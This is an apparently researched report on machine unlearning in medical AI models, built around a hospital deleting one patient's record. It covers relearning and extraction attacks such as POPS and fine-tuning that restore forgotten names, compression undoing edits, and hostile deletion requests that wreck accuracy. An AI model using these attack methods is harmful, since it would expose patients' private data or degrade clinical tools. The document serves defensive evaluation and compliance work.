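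Retraining on one per cent of the data, about a dozen photographs, cut SLUG's forgetting score by more than 80 points. Since the training examples included the names, the model could simply have learned them again. The other seven people provide better evidence, because their photographs were not in the retraining data, yet the model named them 82.0% of the time afterward, up from 21.3%. It must have retained the information needed to name them, so SLUG had mostly suppressed the naming of people in general. The model had probably retained the three forgotten names as well.

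The results for larger shares are harder to interpret. A quarter of the data is about 300 photographs, and a model might learn three new faces from that many. Lin and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a model that had never been trained on these people's data, so it can't show how much of the recovery was recall rather than new learning.

The paper describes MMUnlearner as the most robust method and reports that its forgetting score dropped significantly only at 50% of the data, but the paper's figures show that the score had already fallen to 54.7 at 25%. On a reworded question, the score was still 99.3 at 50%, but by then the model named none of the seven other people either.

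Fine-tuning the models on up to 1,000 images unrelated to the ten celebrities restored nothing. The forgetting scores tended to rise, but the models named fewer and fewer of the people they should still have recognised, so the rise partly reflects general damage.

### POPS: recovery without the deleted data

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *POPS*, assume an attacker who can query and fine-tune the unlearned model and has similar data about other people, but has neither the deleted records nor the original model. Northfield's partner clinic would have that kind of access, and its own patients' records might serve as the similar data.

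Their main tests use MLLMU-Bench, which Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) built from 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that POPS recovers 82% of what gradient ascent had removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they call this near-complete. The figure comes from multiple-choice accuracy, and the same calculation gives lower results for the other measures:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{after attack} - \text{after unlearning}}{\text{before unlearning} - \text{after unlearning}}$$

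| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After POPS | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.5% | 40.2% | 42.9% | 81% |
| Factuality, from 1 to 10 | 5.20 | 3.83 | 4.72 | 65% |
| ROUGE | 51.6 | 38.7 | 46.1 | 57% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 25.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 33% |

The published 82% differs slightly because of rounding. Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so the original model was only 18.5 points above chance. Gradient ascent removed 3.3 of those points, and POPS restored 2.7. The larger problem on this measure is that gradient ascent removed so little.

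Multiple-choice scores also don't distinguish this attack from teaching the model everything again. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on the true answers, it scored 43.1% on multiple choice, almost the same as after POPS. On fill-in-the-blank questions, which are closer to asking for Ruth's name, it scored 23.8%, compared with 18.2% after POPS.

Some of the recovery may be general repair of the model. In another run with gradient ascent, POPS raised accuracy on the forgotten people by 3.7 points and on the retained people by 4.0. The results for MultiDelete, which breaks the link between image and text, suggest a recovery more specific to the forgotten people. Accuracy on them rose from 31.4% to 38.8%, while accuracy on the retained people fell from 37.2% to 29.9%. For MANU, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten people to 43.7%, above the 42.0% from before any unlearning,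 so it must do more than restore what was lost. Running the same attack on a retrained model would show how much accuracy it adds beyond that, but the main comparisons don't include a retrained model.

Two defences lowered the share of lost multiple-choice accuracy that the attack recovered. Adding five rewordings of each forgotten question to the unlearning data reduced it to 41%. A defence from Patil and colleagues, which keeps the deleted answer out of the most likely tokens in the hidden layers, reduced it to 57%. With that defence, the attack still restored 2.5 points, almost as many as without a defence. The percentage is lower mainly because unlearning had removed more accuracy.

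### Fine-tuning on new patients

Northfield's plan to train on new patients next year carries a similar risk, even without an attacker. The closest experiment is in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, by Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026). They took a version of Llama 2 that had learned about *TOFU*'s 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then checked whether it could still give a forgotten author's full name when given their place and date of birth.

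Further training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored few names, although those examples contained the names. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, training on name questions about different authors restored more. With 50 steps of gradient ascent, the facts about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while the questions about different authors restored names after a few updates. A retrained model given the same further training never produced any of the forgotten names, so the names can't have come from the new data.

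Yoon and colleagues trace this to the fixed wording of the answers. In a sentence such as "The patient here is Ruth Alder", unlearning tends to suppress the standard opening more than the name. In a made-up example, the chance that the model names Ruth is

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{name after the opening})$$

Before unlearning, the model begins its answer with "The patient here is" with probability 0.9 and follows that opening with Ruth's name with probability 0.9, so it names her 81% of the time. Unlearning lowers the first probability to 0.001 but the second only to 0.5, so her name appears in 0.05% of answers. Fine-tuning on next year's records then trains the model to use that opening again. If the first probability returns to 0.9 and the second stays at 0.5, the model names Ruth 45% of the time. In a model retrained without her records, the second probability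 would be close to zero, so restoring the opening would not bring her name back.

Northfield would probably use the same software to turn next year's records into questions and answers, so the new examples would have the same wording that restored names in this experiment. Removing names from the new data would also remove many of these sentences, which might help. The training method may matter too, since Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA brought forgotten names back faster than fine-tuning all the weights. They also found that training a model to refuse was far less robust than the unlearning methods, which is a further reason to distrust "I don't know" tuning.

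Fine-tuning on data less like the forgotten material usually restores less of it. In the POPS experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on other people's profiles regained only 12% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy, or 0.4 points. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), training an unlearned text model to sort news articles raised its ROUGE score on forgotten authors from 19.3 to 22.2. But when Yoon and colleagues made a model forget *Harry Potter*, fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as fine-tuning on passages about Harry.

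Northfield might also bring back forgotten data by repairing its model. On MedForget, every method roughly halved the score on the records it was meant to preserve, and the obvious remedy is more training on those records. Fazel and colleagues studied such repairs in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person or thing as a list of numbers and facts as relations between them. To forget a fact, an unlearning method shifts the numbers for the people or things in it, which also damages other facts about them. Further training on those other facts moves the numbers back, which also brings back the forgotten fact. In one case, the model regained about as much as unlearning had removed, even after the researchers subtracted the retrained model's gain.

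No one seems to have published a test of relearning on a biomedical multimodal model. Wu and colleagues tested MedForget with reworded questions and added identifiers but apparently not with further fine-tuning, and the same seems to be true of Xu and colleagues' MLLMU-Med. *ICU-Bench* comes closest, because forgotten information returned during long series of deletions, but those later updates were also unlearning. The evidence that Northfield's model would relearn Ruth's name therefore comes from general models, most of them text-only.

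The simplest precaution is to reword the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, which Yoon and colleagues did with GPT-4o. After 50 unlearning steps on these versions, training on name questions about other authors no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with a ROUGE score of 41 on the retained authors instead of 10. The further training used only the original question format, so the experiment didn't test new records that resemble one of the rewordings.

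### Compressing the weights

A hospital can also change an unlearned model's weights without training it, for example by rounding them to a few allowed values. Engineers often do this to run a model on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 allowed values, usually scaled separately for each small group of weights.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can cancel a small edit. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0313. Both round to 0.03, so the compressed weight is the same with or without unlearning. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, changing each by 0.0001 changes the rounded value of only about one in a hundred.

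Changes this small are realistic. Yoon and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002 when they ran gradient ascent on all the weights. With their training software, each update moves a weight by roughly that much, so 50 updates move it by about 0.0001 at most. MANU's edits should survive better because MANU sets weights to exactly zero, which is normally one of the allowed values.

This arithmetic shows how compression could undo unlearning, but not how often it brings a name back. The few weights whose rounded values change move by a whole step, which might preserve some of the forgetting. Northfield should therefore run its deletion tests on the compressed copy its doctors use. If it unlearned with LoRA and keeps the added matrices separate at full precision, rounding the original weights would leave those matrices unchanged.

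### Methods built to resist relearning

Some methods rehearse the relearning in advance. In Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), Li, Tao and colleagues start from a model that has already been through unlearning. They let a copy relearn the forgotten answers and record how its weights change. They then train the model so that it would still not give those answers if the same change were added to its weights:

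$$L_{UMU} = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda\, D_R(\theta_0 + \Delta,\ \theta + \Delta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the protected model, θ₀ for those of the unlearned model before protection, and Δ for the recorded change. The first term is the forget loss of whichever unlearning method the developer used. *D*_R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set, and λ sets how much it counts.

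Adding Δ to both models in the second term matters for a hospital that wants to keep training. If only the protected model received Δ, the term would penalise every change that training causes, including useful ones, and the model could resist relearning only because it had become bad at learning in general. In a test on sorting news articles, a model protected with Δ on one side only reached 78.9% accuracy after training, compared with 82.0% for plain gradient difference and 85.2% for UMU.

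The next table gives ROUGE scores on forgotten *TOFU* questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model. The forget set has 40 questions about two authors. Li, Tao and colleagues retrained each model on a tenth of these questions and tested it on the rest. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to those two authors.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on 10% | After ordinary instructions |
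|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| RMU with UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 15.4 |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| Gradient difference with UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| NPO with SAM | 19.6 | 22.6 | 19.3 |
| NPO with UMU | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.9 |

RMU had the lowest score after unlearning but by far the highest after retraining, so a hospital that compared methods only by their scores after unlearning would choose the one that performed worst after retraining. UMU helped, but a score of 52.3 is still far too high for the data to count as forgotten.

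All the questions concern the same two authors, so the retraining examples might reveal some of the other answers. That can't explain most of the rise in RMU's score, because NPO's model had the same retraining and its score didn't change, although the model could still learn new tasks. Adding SAM, which tries to make forgetting hold under any small change to the weights, made NPO slightly worse. NPO's resistance to retraining has limits, since Yoon and colleagues brought back names after NPO by training on similarly worded questions.

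For models that take images, *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on the forgotten questions only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This small rise could mean that the knowledge was gone, or that the model learned little from the retraining, even about the examples it was shown. Testing the model on a new task, as Li, Tao and colleagues do, would help distinguish these explanations.

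*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead measures how long a model takes to relearn the deleted data, and combines gradient ascent with noise to lengthen that time. Deeb and Roger object to judging deletion by relearning time, because a method can slow down fine-tuning without removing anything. They fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, with many learning rates and training lengths. The best settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

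Stronger protection can also damage knowledge the model should keep. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) varies the strength of its protection for a text model. At the weakest setting, retraining easily restored the forgotten facts. A setting 100 times as strong resisted retraining better but began to lower accuracy on facts not used in unlearning. The strongest setting also lowered accuracy on the retain set.

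Fazel and colleagues adapted several such defences to knowledge graphs, and none matched a retrained model. Their method predicts how later training will shift the shared numbers and chooses edits that this training is less likely to reverse. Compared with the strongest existing method for knowledge graphs, it cut excess recovery by 46% to 82%, depending on the data and the type of embedding.

UMU would also be awkward for Northfield because its rehearsal trains copies of the model on the forgotten answers. The hospital would have to keep Ruth's record and train on it repeatedly before deleting it, then destroy the copies, which would have relearned her name.

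## What is lost that should have stayed

Unlearning can also remove knowledge that a hospital needs. On MedForget, every method roughly halved the model's score on the records it should have preserved, but many of the questions about those records were about identity. Northfield's doctors care more about whether the model can still find an effusion in a new patient's X-ray.

### Why a patient is hard to separate from a disease

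Training on Ruth's record taught the model her name and, very slightly, what an effusion looks like. Learning both changed many of the same weights. If gradient ascent makes "small left pleural effusion" a less likely answer for her X-ray, it tends to make that answer less likely for similar X-rays too. Ordinary training on those X-rays pushes the weights the opposite way.

*Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (Chen, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports this conflict in small networks that make predictions from hospital records. The researchers compared the direction of change that would make a network forget the deleted patients with the direction that would preserve its performance on the others. Most pairs pointed partly against each other.

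A model can easily spare one example of a common finding such as an effusion, but what it has learned about a rare condition may come from only a few patients. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, analyse a simple learner that gives the right yes-or-no answer for any group with at least one example in its training data, and guesses for all other groups. Deleting some of a group's examples changes nothing, but deleting the last one makes the learner wrong half the time. If the group makes up a share *p* of future patients, then

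$$\text{rise in overall error} = \frac{p}{2}$$

For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, overall error rises by 0.05 percentage points. No hospital would notice, although the model is now only guessing for those patients. (A real model would get worse more gradually.)

Even exact retraining loses some knowledge, because only the deleted records contained it. Approximate unlearning can also erase knowledge that the remaining records still support. Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one shows how much of the loss comes from each cause.

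### Deleting patients who share a disease

The most direct evidence comes from *AMNESIA*, a benchmark from May 2026. It tests a text-only model, Llama 3 8B, so its results don't cover images. It uses 8,820 de-identified patient notes from a public archive of medical papers, in 11 disease categories. A language model wrote eight questions about each patient, 70,560 in total. Half are about facts in the note, and half require the model to combine at least two findings. None are about names, ages or other identifiers.

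The researchers trained the model on the notes and on six of the eight questions per patient, then used gradient difference, KL minimisation, SimNPO or RMU to delete 5% to 25% of the patients. A utility score from 0 to 1 combines five measures of the answers about retained patients. A forgetting score combines four measures of how far the answers about deleted patients differ from the originals.

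A separate score measures leaked medical terms. Software collects disease-related terms from the patient's note, the question and the reference answer, and weights them by frequency:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the terms that appear in the model's answer}}{\text{total weight of all the terms}}$$

Suppose the terms are "metastasis" with a weight of 2, and "chemotherapy" and "lymph node" with a weight of 1 each. An answer that mentions only chemotherapy has a leakage score of 25%. The score misses reworded details. It can also overstate leakage, because a model can repeat a term from the question, or use a common one, without retaining the patient's data.

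When the researchers chose the deleted patients at random, RMU and SimNPO kept utility above 0.9 on factual questions but had forgetting scores below 0.15. Their leakage stayed at about 14% on factual questions and 25% on reasoning questions, however many patients were deleted. KL minimisation forgot only because the model printed repeated tokens, and its utility was close to zero. Gradient difference may also have forgotten little at 5% deletion, where its leakage on factual questions was 14.3%, the same as for RMU and SimNPO, although *AMNESIA* describes it as balanced for deletions of up to 15%. At 20%, it collapsed.

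The results changed when all the deleted patients had the same disease. The next table gives approximate utility scores for the retained patients with that disease.

| Deleted patients | Method | 441 deleted | Largest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (up to 2,205) | RMU | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Cancer (up to 2,205) | SimNPO | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Infectious or immune disease (up to 1,764) | RMU | 0.87 | 0.62 |
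| Infectious or immune disease (up to 1,764) | SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Utility for patients with other diseases stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. Gradient difference and KL minimisation reduced utility more, to near zero for patients with the same disease and to between 0.50 and 0.77 for others.

The largest cancer deletion removed 2,205 of 2,669 cancer patients. A model retrained without them would still have seen the notes and answers of the other 464, and would presumably answer questions about those patients well. So the unlearning methods, rather than the missing data, probably caused most of the fall to 0.37. An average over all retained patients would hide this fall, because the 464 make up only 7% of them.

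Forgetting improved as the damage grew. As RMU deleted more cancer patients' data, its forgetting score rose from below 0.2 to about 0.6, and its leakage on reasoning questions fell from 24.6% to 12.7%. The model seems to have lost much of its general knowledge of cancer, along with the deleted patients' details.

*AMNESIA* warns that deleting patients' data in batches could harm the care of patients who never asked for deletion. That is plausible, but the utility score measures what the model retains about patients in its training data, not whether it can diagnose cancer in a new patient.

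### Diagnosing new patients

Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, do test on new patients, again with text alone. They used two small medical language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, to predict which of ten common diagnoses apply to an intensive-care patient. Some of these diagnoses tend to occur together, such as diabetes and coronary artery disease. Making a model forget a patient with both could therefore disturb the link it has learned between them, which still holds for other patients.

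The benchmark has three levels of severity. The lowest removes 64 to 512 randomly chosen records from a training set of 30,257. The middle level removes 64 to 256, half of which resemble records that stay. The highest removes 3% to 5% of the training set, or 907 to 1,513 records.

The researchers compared four unlearning methods. They ran gradient ascent with and without training on the retain set. Adversarial unlearning uses altered copies of the records to be forgotten, and one version also protects important weights. "Bad teacher" trains the model to imitate a poor model on the forgotten records and a good one on the retained records. SCRUB moves the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forgotten records and keeps them close on the retained ones.

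The table shows results after removing 128 records at the middle level. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed diagnoses against false ones and gives all ten diagnoses equal weight.

| Model | BioLinkBERT, new patients | BioLinkBERT, deleted patients | BioBERT, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
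| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial, protecting weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Bad teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Gradient ascent alone ruined both models while deleting only 0.4% of the records. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCRUB best balances performance and privacy, and with BioBERT it was the only method that stayed close to the retrained model at every deletion size. But its score on the deleted patients was slightly higher than before unlearning, so it may have forgotten very little. Their membership test can't show how much it forgot, because the test's accuracy was already close to chance before any deletion.

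The damage may also be overstated, because the researchers write that they kept the version of each model with the lowest F1 on a validation set. Taken literally, this means they kept the most damaged version. The results don't cover rare diseases, since the ten diagnoses are the most frequent of 1,266 categories.

### Accuracy and fairness in COVID-19 screening

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on records from Oxford University Hospitals to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They tested it on later Oxford patients and on patients from three other UK hospital trusts. They deleted up to 10% of the training records in steps of 1%, starting each step from the model left by the previous one.

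The accuracy measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of infected patients the model detects against the share of uninfected patients it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. This area is the same AUC used for membership tests, and here it is the chance that a random infected patient scores above a random uninfected one.

The fairness gap is the standard deviation of the detection rates for infected patients across ethnic groups, so zero means equal rates. Before any deletion, the model had an AUROC of 0.880 and a fairness gap of 0.060 on later Oxford patients.

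| Model | AUROC, 1% deleted | AUROC, 5% deleted | AUROC, 10% deleted | Fairness gap, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.054 |
| SCRUB | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.799 | 0.070 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.839 | 0.066 |
| Fair unlearning | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.862 | 0.046 |

Retraining without a tenth of the records lowered the AUROC by 0.005, while SCRUB lowered it by 0.081. Nearly all of SCRUB's loss therefore came from the method rather than the missing data.

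SCRUB did poorly here and well in *REMEDI*, but the results are hard to compare because ten successive deletions may do more damage than one. Chen and colleagues also accepted settings for the competing methods as long as AUROC stayed above 0.7, so gentler settings might have preserved more.

Fair unlearning, their own method, extends the idea of removing the overlap between forgetting and retaining. It adds a fairness loss, which penalises different predictions for patients from different groups who have the same true diagnosis. The method then changes the forget gradient *g*_F to

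$$g_F' = g_F - (g_F \cdot v_1)\,v_1 - (g_F \cdot v_2)\,v_2$$

Here *v*₁ is the retain gradient and *v*₂ is the part of the fairness gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. Suppose that in a model with three weights, *g*_F is (3, 4, 5), the retain gradient is (1, 0, 0) and the fairness gradient is (1, 1, 0). Then *v*₁ is (1, 0, 0), *v*₂ is (0, 1, 0), and the forgetting step uses only (0, 0, 5). To a first approximation, this step changes neither performance on retained patients nor fairness. The method adds separate steps to improve both.

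This method kept AUROC much higher than SCRUB did, though 0.013 to 0.031 below the retrained model across the four trusts. The smaller fairness gap is weaker evidence about deletion, because the method trains directly for fairness and ordinary retraining does not. The same fairness training might have helped a retrained model just as much.

Some of the fairness gaps are also calculated from very few patients. At Portsmouth, the gap rose from 0.087 to 0.148 after gradient ascent and to 0.112 after retraining. The Portsmouth data include only 15 patients recorded as Chinese, and at the overall infection rate only one or two of them would have had COVID-19. One missed case could change that group's detection rate by half or more.

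Preserving accuracy didn't guarantee privacy. After fair unlearning of 1% of the records, a membership test could separate them from unseen records with an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.521 for the retrained model. After fair unlearning of 10%, the AUC was 0.512, close to guessing. Ruth's single request is more like the 1% case.

### Rare diseases in medical images

Common diseases supply most of the training examples, so they also dominate the gradients that many methods use to choose which weights to change. Huang and Wang (2026), in *GRIN+*, argue that this can lead a method to erase features needed for rare diseases. They choose weights with a large forget gradient and a small retain gradient, and multiply each score by a factor for the forgotten record's class:

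$$w_c = \frac{N}{C \times n_c}$$

*N* is the number of forgotten records, *C* is the number of classes, and *n*_c is the number of forgotten records in class *c*. If 100 forgotten scans fall into four classes, a class with five of them gets a factor of 5, and a class with 50 gets a factor of 0.5.

Adding this factor raised accuracy on retained brain MRI scans from 65.2% to 81.9%. A further limit on the updates raised it to 84.1%, close to the retrained model's 83.6%. These are overall accuracies for an image classifier, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for rare diseases. For a single patient like Ruth, the factor would have no effect, because it would multiply every score by the same number and leave the ranking of the weights unchanged.

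### Many requests, or hostile ones

Small losses from repeated deletions add up. If each deletion reduced a model's remaining performance by 3%, the model would lose 46% of its performance after 20 deletions. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that one deletion by gradient ascent barely affected Llama 3 8B, but that accuracy on retained data fell sharply after 25 in a row.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports results for four successive deletions from a model trained on news articles. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first deletion to 0.298 after the fourth. With an added term that separates forgotten from retained material inside the model, the score fell only from 0.423 to 0.410, but forgetting became weaker with each request. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts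 each update so that it interferes less with earlier deletions. It reports better general performance without weaker forgetting, also on text models.

The loss of accuracy also depends on who requests deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 everyday pictures, deleted 9,000 of them in batches and retrained the classifier after each batch. Accuracy ended at 83.2% when they chose the pictures at random, but at 62.7% when they repeatedly chose those that contributed most to the current model's accuracy. The unlearning method SCRUB lost much less accuracy than retraining did, but that could mean the deleted pictures still influenced the model.

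Patients couldn't coordinate this precisely, because the strategy requires the whole training set. But a data leak at an HIV clinic could lead many patients with the same condition to ask for deletion at once, and retained patients suffered in that situation in *AMNESIA*.

A hostile requester can do far more damage with far fewer records. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) submitted unlearning requests for altered images that had never been in the training data. They tested gradient ascent and two variants that also use the retain set. Requests of 10 to 100 images cut test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%, and to 0.4% on the larger ImageNet. Even without access to the weights, the attack cut accuracy to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. None of six ways of vetting requests stopped the altered images without also blocking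 many honest requests.

Northfield could avoid this attack by accepting only a patient's identity and unlearning its own stored copy of the record. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a similar rule for language models, in which the user names the target and the system decides what to unlearn. This wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the records before training, or if many real patients coordinated their requests.

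Damage can also be narrow enough to escape notice. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on text models in which deletion requests damage knowledge about a subject that none of the requests mentions. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) adds that honest requests arriving at the same time as an attack can strengthen or weaken it.

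### What a clinic should test again

After each deletion, a clinic should first repeat its overall accuracy tests on patients the model never trained on. As rules of thumb, Chen and colleagues suggest closer monitoring if AUROC falls by 3% to 5%, a review of whether to retrain if it falls by 5% to 10%, and immediate retraining if it falls by more than 10%. SCRUB's fall from 0.880 to 0.799 is a 9.2% loss, so even that would not trigger immediate retraining.

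Each version should always be compared with the model from before the first deletion. SCRUB lost about 1% per step on average, so a clinic that compared each version only with the previous one might never have seen a warning.

Calibration needs its own test because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can't detect a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of an effusion have one. Halving every probability would leave AUROC unchanged, but a doctor who acts on any risk above 20% would miss every patient whose original estimate was between 20% and 40%. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that malicious deletion requests can distort a model's uncertainty while leaving its predicted labels the same.

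Rare diseases need separate scores, but a hospital may have only 20 test X-rays of a rare tumour. If the model recognises 18 of them before unlearning and 16 after, the difference could be chance. If the hospital saves the old model's answers, a radiologist can review each case where the answer changed. Diseases that the deleted patients had need the most attention, because unlearning is most likely to reduce accuracy for retained patients with the same disease.

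The clinic should also compare detection rates and false alarms across ethnic groups, ages and hospital sites, and report how many patients each figure is based on. For a model like Northfield's, the clinic should run these tests on written reports as well as yes-or-no answers, because a model can answer "Yes" when asked about an effusion and still leave it out of a draft report.

If a test fails and the clinic repairs the model with more training, it also has to repeat its deletion tests, because the extra training can bring back forgotten information.

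## Duties to delete and the alternatives to unlearning

In Europe, Ruth's right to ask for deletion comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. Ruth could use it if Northfield no longer needs her data for its original purpose or used the data unlawfully. She could also use it if she withdraws her consent and the hospital has no other legal basis, or if she objects to the use and the hospital has no overriding reason to continue. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The UK version of Article 17 in force in July 2026 adds a ground for people who were the subject of malicious allegations, but it does not mention models.

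The right to erasure does not apply where a hospital needs the data to meet a legal obligation, carry out a public task, protect public health or deal with legal claims. Research is also exempt if erasure would probably make it impossible or seriously impair it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the same exceptions for the EU version of the right.

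Northfield will probably have to keep Ruth's X-ray in her medical file, but keeping the copy in its training data is harder to justify. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) argues that erasing one person's data is unlikely to prevent an organisation from training its system, so the organisation is unlikely to have a good reason to refuse the request. This argument is weaker when the training data contains only five examples of a rare tumour. A public hospital might also argue that training the model is part of its public task, but the ICO considers that an unlikely legal basis for training AI.

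### When the duty reaches the model

According to the ICO, an organisation that erases training data does not have to erase the models trained on it, unless they contain the data or someone could infer the data from them. Some older types of model store a few training examples by design, and erasing one may require retraining or deleting the model. Northfield's model would instead leak data by accident. The ICO accepts that people may find it difficult or impossible to exercise their rights in such cases, because the organisation may be unable to tell whether a request has any basis without evidence from the person. Ruth is badly placed to provide any because she is an outsider. The ICO still expects organisations to test their models for leaks regularly.

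In its December 2024 *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the ICO rejected the industry's suggestion that output filters could meet these duties, because filters may not be enough when the data stays in the model. The ICO wants organisations to be able to handle requests about the trained model too, if it contains personal data. But it describes current unlearning techniques as not scalable to large generative models, which leaves retraining or deletion as the obvious ways to comply.

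None of this is binding law. The ICO's *About this guidance* describes its AI guidance as advice, not a statutory code, and in May the ICO (2026) was still developing an AI code of practice.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives a more detailed test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under this test, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so they may demand less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. Northfield shares its weights with a partner clinic, so it would have to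 consider attacks that require access to the weights.

The test covers every patient, so a model that forgot Ruth would still not be anonymous if it revealed details about someone else. Withstanding the known attacks isn't conclusive either, because the EDPB treats that only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tried. If a hospital could show that its model was anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to running it.

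If a hospital used patient data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase that part of the dataset. If this isn't possible, the regulator can order the hospital to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. It mentions unlearning only among the extra safeguards that can help an organisation justify using personal data, and does not say unlearning counts as erasure.

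It is therefore unclear whether Article 17 requires a hospital to erase a patient's influence from a model's weights. Porter and colleagues described the question as legally untested in July 2026. A court might treat weights that can produce Ruth's name as a copy of her data, or it might decide that Northfield had done enough once nobody could realistically extract her name from them.

### Opt-outs and American law

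The European Health Data Space is an EU law that opens health records to research and other secondary uses. Most of its rules on these uses apply from March 2029. Under Article 71, people can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but the opt-out affects only permits that the authorities approve afterwards. A permit can last ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. If a company received a permit on 1 March and a patient opted out on 2 March, the company could keep using the patient's record until the permit expired.

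Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, explain that the opt-out doesn't remove data from projects already under way because removal would damage the integrity of the results and make the analyses impossible to check. Their guideline isn't binding, but this rule is in the law itself, so the opt-out creates no duty to unlearn. The opt-out also doesn't replace the GDPR's right to object, and a patient may therefore have both.

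The same law's limits on downloads could affect models more. Researchers must work with the records in a secure computing environment, and Article 73 allows them to download only non-personal data from it. If the authorities applied the EDPB's test to trained models, a model that could reveal patients' details would have to stay in that environment.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives patients no general right to have their records deleted. They can see their records, ask for corrections and withdraw a written authorisation, but withdrawal does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the audit-to-forget software, wrongly list HIPAA among the laws that let people have their data deleted. HIPAA matters more before training, because its privacy rule does not cover properly de-identified data. An American hospital may still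 have to delete data under a research consent form or a contract. The Federal Trade Commission has also ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

### The options compared

| Option | What the hospital does after a request | What this guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Repeats the fine-tuning without the record | The new model never trained on the record | A full training run |
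| Sharded training | Retrains the one model that used the record | The same | Several models to store and run, often with lower accuracy |
| Separate adapters | Drops or retrains one adapter | The same, if no other part trained on the record | Adapters may work poorly together |
| Differential privacy | Nothing, or retrains after many requests | A limit on how much one patient's data could change the model | Lower accuracy, especially for rare conditions |
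| Certified unlearning | Adjusts the weights, with noise to hide what remains | A limit on the difference from a retrained model | Available mainly for simple models |
| Searchable store | Deletes the documents | The weights never contained them | The model learns nothing from them |
| Approximate unlearning | Trains the model further or edits its weights | Nothing beyond the results of tests | Damage to other knowledge, and much testing |

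These guarantees cover only the data the hospital controls and the model it uses next, not the base model's training data or copies of an older model.

### Retraining, in full or in shards

Porter and colleagues describe full retraining as prohibitive for large models because it can take days or weeks. Northfield only has to repeat its own fine-tuning. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has up to a month to respond to a request, so if this takes ten hours, the hospital could handle several requests with a single run.

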